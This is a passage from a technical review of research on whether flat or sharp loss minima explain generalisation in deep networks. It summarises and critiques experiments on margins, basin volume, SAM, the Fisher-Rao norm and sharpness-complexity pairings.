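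Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, looked for the same effect in deep networks. They needed networks that fit the training data but generalise badly, and made them by "poisoning" the loss:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1-\beta}{|D_t|}\sum_{D_t}-\log p+\frac{\beta}{|D_p|}\sum_{D_p}-\log(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability of the correct class, $D_t$ is the training set and $D_p$ is a second set from the same distribution. The first term rewards correct answers on the training set, and the second rewards wrong answers on the other set. The fraction $\beta$ controls how much poison each batch contains.

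Huang and colleagues first trained six-layer, fully connected networks to separate two classes of points arranged in a spiral. The normally trained network had a decision boundary far from the training points. The poisoned network also classified every training point correctly, but many of the points sat on small islands or narrow peninsulas inside the other class's region. When they plotted the loss with filter normalisation, the poisoned minimum was much sharper. They repeated the comparison with two ResNet-18 networks trained on SVHN from the same initial weights. Both reached 100% training accuracy, but test accuracy was 97.1% for the flat minimum and 28.2% for the sharp one.

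*Unveiling the structure of wide flat minima in neural networks* (2021) gives theoretical support for the link between flatness and large margins. It shows that, in simplified non-convex networks that can be analysed with methods from statistical physics, wide flat minima form where many high-margin solutions lie close together. These solutions are exponentially rarer than those with zero margin, but they cluster in particular regions.

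The link between flatness and margins has limits in deep networks. Weights in later layers act on activations, so flatness there only protects against changes to the activations. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, prove that flatness implies robustness to small input changes near the training data, but not further away. They also found that images altered to fool a network often lie in large flat regions where the network is confidently wrong. A flat loss around an image can therefore mean that the network is very confident, whether or not it is right.

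### The all-layer margin

Colin Wei and Tengyu Ma defined a quantity that lies between the two accounts in *Improved sample complexities for deep networks and robust classification via an all-layer margin* (2020). An input margin disturbs only the image. The all-layer margin allows a disturbance at every layer, each scaled by the length of the activations entering that layer. If the network applies the layers $f_1,\dots,f_L$ in turn, the disturbed activations are

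$$h_1=f_1(x)+\delta_1\|x\|,\qquad h_i=f_i(h_{i-1})+\delta_i\|h_{i-1}\| .$$

The all-layer margin of an example is the smallest total disturbance $\sqrt{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|^2}$ that makes the network give a wrong answer.

In a fully connected layer, such a disturbance is the same as a change to the weights. If the layer multiplies $h$ by $W$, then

$$Wh+\delta\|h\|=(W+E)h,\qquad E=\frac{\delta h^\top}{\|h\|},$$

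and the Frobenius norm of $E$ is $\|\delta\|$. If the disturbances apply only to the layers with weights, the all-layer margin is therefore the shortest distance the weights must move before the network gets that example wrong. The match is not exact for convolutional layers, where one filter weight acts at many positions at once.

The all-layer margin is closely related to worst-case sharpness with groups of one example. Sharpness measures how much the loss can rise when the weights move by up to a fixed distance, while the all-layer margin measures how large a perturbation is needed to produce a wrong answer. Wei and Ma use the all-layer margin to prove a bound on test error without the exponential dependence on depth that a product of spectral norms can introduce.

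The all-layer margin also depends on the scale of the weights. In the two-weight network with output $w_1w_2$, input 1 and a positive label, the smallest disturbance that causes a wrong answer brings the smaller weight to zero. The all-layer margin is therefore 1 at (1, 1) and 0.1 at (10, 0.1), although the two networks compute the same function. If each disturbance is measured relative to the size of the weight, the margin is 1 at both points.

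### A narrow gap without memorisation

Huang and colleagues' bad networks had narrow margins because they had to get other examples wrong. It is less clear what happens when the right answer itself requires a narrow margin, which they tested with two classes of points on concentric rings. When the gap between the inner rings was wide, networks found the natural circular boundary. When they narrowed the gap, SGD produced boundaries that cut out points of the rarer class one by one and stayed away from the more numerous class. They take this as evidence that networks fail when the good solution is sharp, although they show only two networks for the narrow gap.

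Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis ran a larger version of this experiment in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025). They trained a three-layer, fully connected network on 100 points, half on an outer circle and half on an inner one. In one series, they randomised between 0% and 90% of the labels. In the other, they kept the labels correct and increased the inner circle's radius from 0 to 0.9 times the outer circle's radius. They used the same 100 sets of initial weights and the same order of training data for each setting.

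The two series gave the following results, with sharpness measured by the Fisher-Rao norm and by relative flatness, which is larger at sharper minima.

| Change to the data | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More random labels | 100% | mostly falls | rises sharply |
| Narrower gap, correct labels | 100% | 100% | rises, but far less |

The second row shows that a sharp minimum is not always a sign of memorisation. When the gap between the classes is narrow, any correct boundary must pass close to the training points, so the minimum is sharper even though the network has learned the right rule. None of these networks failed, unlike those trained on Huang and colleagues' pinched rings, so a narrow margin alone does not stop SGD from finding the good solution.

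Some of the rise in sharpness in this experiment could come from lower confidence instead of the shape of the boundary. All the networks with correct labels trained for 300 epochs, and a narrower gap is harder to fit, so the networks trained on narrower gaps may have ended with smaller logits and more loss left to reduce. For two classes and output margin $q$, one example's contribution to the Fisher-Rao norm is proportional to $q(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. This product falls from 0.24 at a margin of 2 to 0.0005 at a margin of 10.

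### Sharper networks with higher test accuracy

Mason-Williams and colleagues argue from these results that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned, and that a harder function may need a sharper minimum. They tested this on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with and without weight decay, data augmentation and SAM. They ran each method ten times, using the same ten combinations of initial weights and data order for every method.

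The table gives their averages. The training accuracy is the sum of the reported test accuracy and generalisation gap. SAM's radius is 0.05 unless the table gives another value.

| Training | Test accuracy | Training accuracy | Fisher-Rao norm | Relative flatness measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.0% | 100% | 0.03 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 100% | 0.07 | 60 |
| SAM, radius 0.0025 | 73.3% | 100% | 0.02 | 22 |
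| SAM | 79.4% | 100% | 0.11 | 75 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2% | 100% | 0.13 | 89 |
| SAM, radius 0.25 | 83.5% | 93.3% | 8.71 | 4,876 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 99.0% | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 97.7% | 5.57 | 4,971 |
| SAM, radius 0.5 | 62.9% | 64.5% | 14.77 | 4,156 |

The most accurate network, trained with augmentation and SAM, was among the sharpest, and the baseline was among the flattest. The most accurate network also classified 71.4% of corrupted images correctly, compared with 58.6% for the baseline, and its confidence matched its accuracy more closely. Two runs of this network with different random seeds disagreed on 6.9% of test images, compared with 28.2% for two runs of the baseline.

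These results show that a flatter network is not always a better one. They are weaker evidence that accurate networks need sharp minima, because very large sharpness values occur only where the network did not fit all its training images. When the SAM radius rose from 0.05 to 0.25, training accuracy dropped from 100% to 93.3% and the Fisher-Rao norm rose about eightyfold. Training images that the network gets wrong, or only just gets right, contribute most to this norm. A large norm may therefore mostly reflect remaining training loss, which is expected when augmentation or a strong SAM penalty stops a network from becoming extremely confident.

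Among the networks with 100% training accuracy, the differences are much smaller. SAM with a radius of 0.05 raised test accuracy by 7.4 points and roughly tripled the Fisher-Rao norm. With a radius of 0.0025, the network was flatter and slightly more accurate than the baseline. On TinyImageNet, a harder set of small images, SAM alone lowered the Fisher-Rao norm from 0.48 to 0.43 and raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7%.

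Another experiment trained the same architecture on CIFAR-10 with an increasing share of random labels and measured sharpness on the correct labels. The Fisher-Rao norm rose from 0.03 with no random labels to 108 with 20% and 283 with 100%. Mason-Williams and colleagues attribute this to a more complex function producing a sharper minimum, but a network that has fitted wrong labels is not at a minimum of the loss on the correct ones. If every mislabelled image contributed equally, the norm would grow with the square root of their share, and so double between 20% and 80% random labels. It grew by a factor of 2.2, from 108 to 242. The norm therefore seems mainly to reflect how many images the network misclassifies.

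The experiment with two circles is the best evidence for the claim that sharpness reflects the learned function. The claim is also partly true by construction, since the Fisher-Rao norm depends only on the network's outputs, the loss and the depth. It can't predict anything without a definition of complexity that one can compute before measuring sharpness. Mason-Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they have no such definition, and that the causal relationship between training method, function and sharpness remains unresolved.

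### Basin volume and the size of the training set

If networks with narrow margins also fit the training data, something must keep ordinary training from finding them. Huang and colleagues propose that these networks lie in narrow basins, and that training is more likely to end in the wide basins around flat minima because those take up more volume.

They define the basin as the region around a minimum where the training loss stays below 0.1. If $r(\phi)$ is the distance one can travel in direction $\phi$ before reaching the edge, the volume is

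$$V=\omega_n\,\mathbb E_\phi\big[r(\phi)^n\big],$$

where $n$ is the number of weights and $\omega_n$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions. They estimated the average from 3,000 random directions. On SVHN, the basins of good minima were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those of bad ones.

The volume of a basin scales with its width raised to the power of the number of weights. Huang and colleagues' ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 had 269,722 weights. In a network of that size, a basin only 9% wider in every direction has a volume about 10,000 orders of magnitude larger. If training resembles a random search, small differences in sharpness could therefore have a huge effect on which minimum it finds.

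Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, used the same volume to ask why more training data helps. They trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and other datasets, and measured the volume of every minimum on the loss of one small subset. Every network whose training data included that subset fitted it. On the loss of 60 MNIST images, the network trained on only those images had the largest basin, while the one trained on all 60,000 had a much smaller basin and far better test accuracy.

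These networks all have the same architecture and their sharpness is measured on the same images, so the objection that minima on different loss surfaces cannot be compared does not apply to this counterexample. Among the networks that fit 60 images, the flattest do not generalise best. However, the better networks were found using information from thousands of other images, so the result does not show that training on the 60 images alone could have reached them. Fan and colleagues think it could not, because the basins of these networks are too small to find. As they add data, the basins of the poor solutions shrink faster than those of the good ones, until a solution that was relatively sharp has the largest basin.

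For image datasets, they also found a simple relation between the number of training images $D$ and the radius of the basin that training finds:

$$r_{\max}\propto D^{\alpha},$$

with $\alpha$ negative. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, $\alpha$ was −0.234, so with a thousand times as many images the radius is about a fifth as large, while test accuracy rose from 23.0% to 75.5%. For a convolutional network on MNIST, $\alpha$ was −0.085, compared with −0.184 for a fully connected one. The networks that did better with little data tended to have basins that shrank less.

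Training on more data improves accuracy but shrinks the basins. SAM and small batches also improved accuracy, but they led to larger basins than ordinary training on the same data. When Fan and colleagues added mislabelled images instead of correct ones, the basins shrank much more. Flatness can therefore be a useful guide for choosing between training methods on a fixed dataset, even though it ranks networks trained on different amounts of data in the wrong order.

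The volume estimate has several flaws, which Fan and colleagues describe:

- It includes only points that a straight line from the minimum can reach without leaving the basin, although low-loss regions curve.
- The average of $r^n$ depends almost entirely on the longest of the sampled distances, so one lucky direction can make a small basin look large.
- Rescaling layers can change it, though filter normalisation reduces this.

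They argue that the differences between image classifiers are large enough to outweigh these errors. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, random moves usually travelled further from the low-data minima, whether measured by average, minimum or maximum distance.

The pattern did not hold everywhere. With enough data on the spiral points and on modular arithmetic, training found minima with smaller basins than those from larger datasets, though the differences were comparable to those between random seeds. Surprisingly, a small network's basin also shrank steadily during grokking, as the network moved from memorising modular arithmetic to solving it. In Han and colleagues' transformers, by contrast, relative flatness indicated a flatter minimum when generalisation began. The networks and the measures both differ, so whether grokking leads to flatter or sharper minima seems to depend on how one measures them.

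Volume may not be a separate explanation. Pakman and colleagues argue that solutions which generalise have a large volume because the architecture and the distribution of initial weights favour simple functions, so many more weight settings compute each simple function than each complicated one. They add that a training set alone cannot determine which solutions generalise, since that depends on the data the network is later given. Saying that good solutions have a large volume therefore describes the match between the network's bias and the task but does not explain it.

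### Replacing sharpness with a property of the function

*Are Flat Minima an Illusion?* (2026) takes the rescaling argument further, concluding that the geometry of the weights cannot cause anything because rescaling can raise the Hessian of any minimum a hundredfold without changing a prediction. It instead proposes "weakness", which is roughly the number of compatible ways to extend the learned function to further cases. Rescaling cannot change weakness, because weakness depends on what the network computes.

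The evidence comes from 100 networks with the same architecture and training. On MNIST, the rank correlation with generalisation was 0.374 for weakness and −0.226 for sharpness, and a measure of simplicity did not predict generalisation. On Fashion-MNIST, the correlation for weakness was 0.384. These correlations are modest, and both datasets are easy. If the negative correlation for sharpness means that sharper networks generalised worse, it is consistent with the flatness account. In that case, the results show that weakness predicted generalisation better than sharpness did, but not that flatness is an illusion.

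A second argument concerns the amount of data. On MNIST, the accuracy difference linked to batch size shrank from 1.6% with 2,000 training images to 0.02% with 60,000, and the paper concludes that a quantity whose predictive power depends on the amount of data must be a confounder. This doesn't follow, because nearly every network trained on 60,000 MNIST images is accurate, which leaves even a genuine cause little to affect. Elsayed and colleagues' large-margin loss likewise helped most when training data were scarce.

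### Pairing sharpness with complexity

Cheng and colleagues keep sharpness but combine it with a measure of complexity. The PAC-Bayes bound motivates this pairing, but Jiang and colleagues' scores that merged the two into one number did not do especially well. Cheng and colleagues suspected the merging formula was at fault, so they tested the pair without one.

Four measures of sharpness and four of complexity give sixteen pairs. The sharpness measures are the trace and the largest eigenvalue of the adaptive Hessian, and a large-radius version of each. The complexity measures are the length of the weight vector, the path norm, the product of spectral norms, and a new quantity called the function norm.

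To compute the function norm, one takes the network's logits on a fixed set of reference images and centres each image's logits by subtracting their average. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the centred logits. For the cat picture with logits 4, 1 and 0, the average is 1.67, the centred logits are 2.33, −0.67 and −1.67, and the norm is 2.94. Adding the same constant to all of an image's logits changes neither the norm nor the probabilities. Two weight settings that compute the same function have the same function norm, so the norm would be identical in Zhang and Louis's paired training runs, where the weights differ enormously in size.

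The test looks only at pairs of networks in which one has both lower sharpness and lower complexity than the other. That network should have the smaller generalisation gap, and the Pareto contradiction rate is the share of these pairs in which it has the larger one. Here are four imaginary networks with one sharpness measure and two rival complexity measures.

| Network | Sharpness | Complexity I | Complexity II | Generalisation gap |
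|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2% |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4% |
| C | 4 | 2 | 3 | 6% |
| D | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8% |

With complexity I, the test applies to three of the six pairs. On both measures, A is lower than C and D, and B is lower than D. The lower network has the smaller gap in all three pairs, so the contradiction rate is 0%. With complexity II, B is lower than A and C, and D is lower than C. Only the prediction for B and C is right, so the contradiction rate is 66.7%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

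Sharpness alone misranks two of the six pairs here, and complexity I alone misranks one. The two measures agree on half of the pairs and rank all of those correctly. Leaving out the pairs on which they disagree makes the error rate look better than an ordinary one, which counts every pair. If two measures each misranked 20% of the pairs, and their errors were independent, they would agree on 68% of the pairs and be wrong on only 5.9% of those.

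Cheng and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with different learning rates, batch sizes, weight decay and momentum, and kept the networks with a training loss of at most 0.01. Each setting had at least 24 networks. The table gives contradiction rates for networks trained with SGD. The large-radius trace uses noise with a standard deviation of half each weight's size.

| Networks | Trace and weight length | Large-radius trace and weight length | Large-radius trace and function norm |
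|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| VGG-13, CIFAR-10 | 13.4% | 6.0% | 2.8% |
| ResNet-18 without batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 49.5% | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| VGG-13 without batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 61.0% | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| These four collections pooled | 65.6% | 29.9% | 2.1% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 2.4% | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| Wide ResNet without batch normalisation, CIFAR-100 | 51.0% | 40.0% | 31.3% |

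The radius matters most for networks without batch normalisation. For ResNet-18, replacing the ordinary trace with the large-radius version cut the rate from 49.5% to 3.4%, with the complexity measure unchanged. Using the largest eigenvalue instead of the trace made much less difference. For VGG-13 without batch normalisation, the rates were 61.0% and 59.0% at an infinitesimal radius, and 3.0% and 5.6% at the large radius.

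Function norm matters most when the networks come from different architectures. In the pooled collection, the length of the weight vector failed and function norm did not, probably because that length means different things in different architectures. The improvement over single measures is also larger than the test's leniency would produce. For ResNet-18 without batch normalisation, the large-radius trace alone misranked 19.1% of all pairs and function norm alone misranked 16.2%. If their errors were independent, the contradiction rate would be 4.4%, but it was 1.5%.

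In all the regressions that Cheng and colleagues ran with function norm, a larger norm went with a larger gap. Larger logits usually mean larger raw output margins, so networks with larger raw margins tended to have larger gaps, which is awkward for the margin account. This may be because the gap was measured in loss, which larger logits can widen without any extra mistakes. The rise in loss at a radius of half of each weight may also depend heavily on the size of the logits. The strong results could then partly reflect the scale of the logits, which affects both measures and the gap. Repeating the analysis with the gap in error would test this.

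Cheng and colleagues pooled networks across architectures, optimisers and datasets, which is a demanding test. They did not pool across augmentation recipes, and Andriushchenko and colleagues had found that sharpness largely stops tracking test error when the recipe varies.

The generalisation of Wide ResNets without batch normalisation remains unexplained. The best single measure, function norm, misranked 29.1% of their pairs, and the best of the sixteen combinations had a contradiction rate of 27.7%, so adding sharpness barely helped. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether better measurements of the same two factors would help or whether explaining these networks requires a third.
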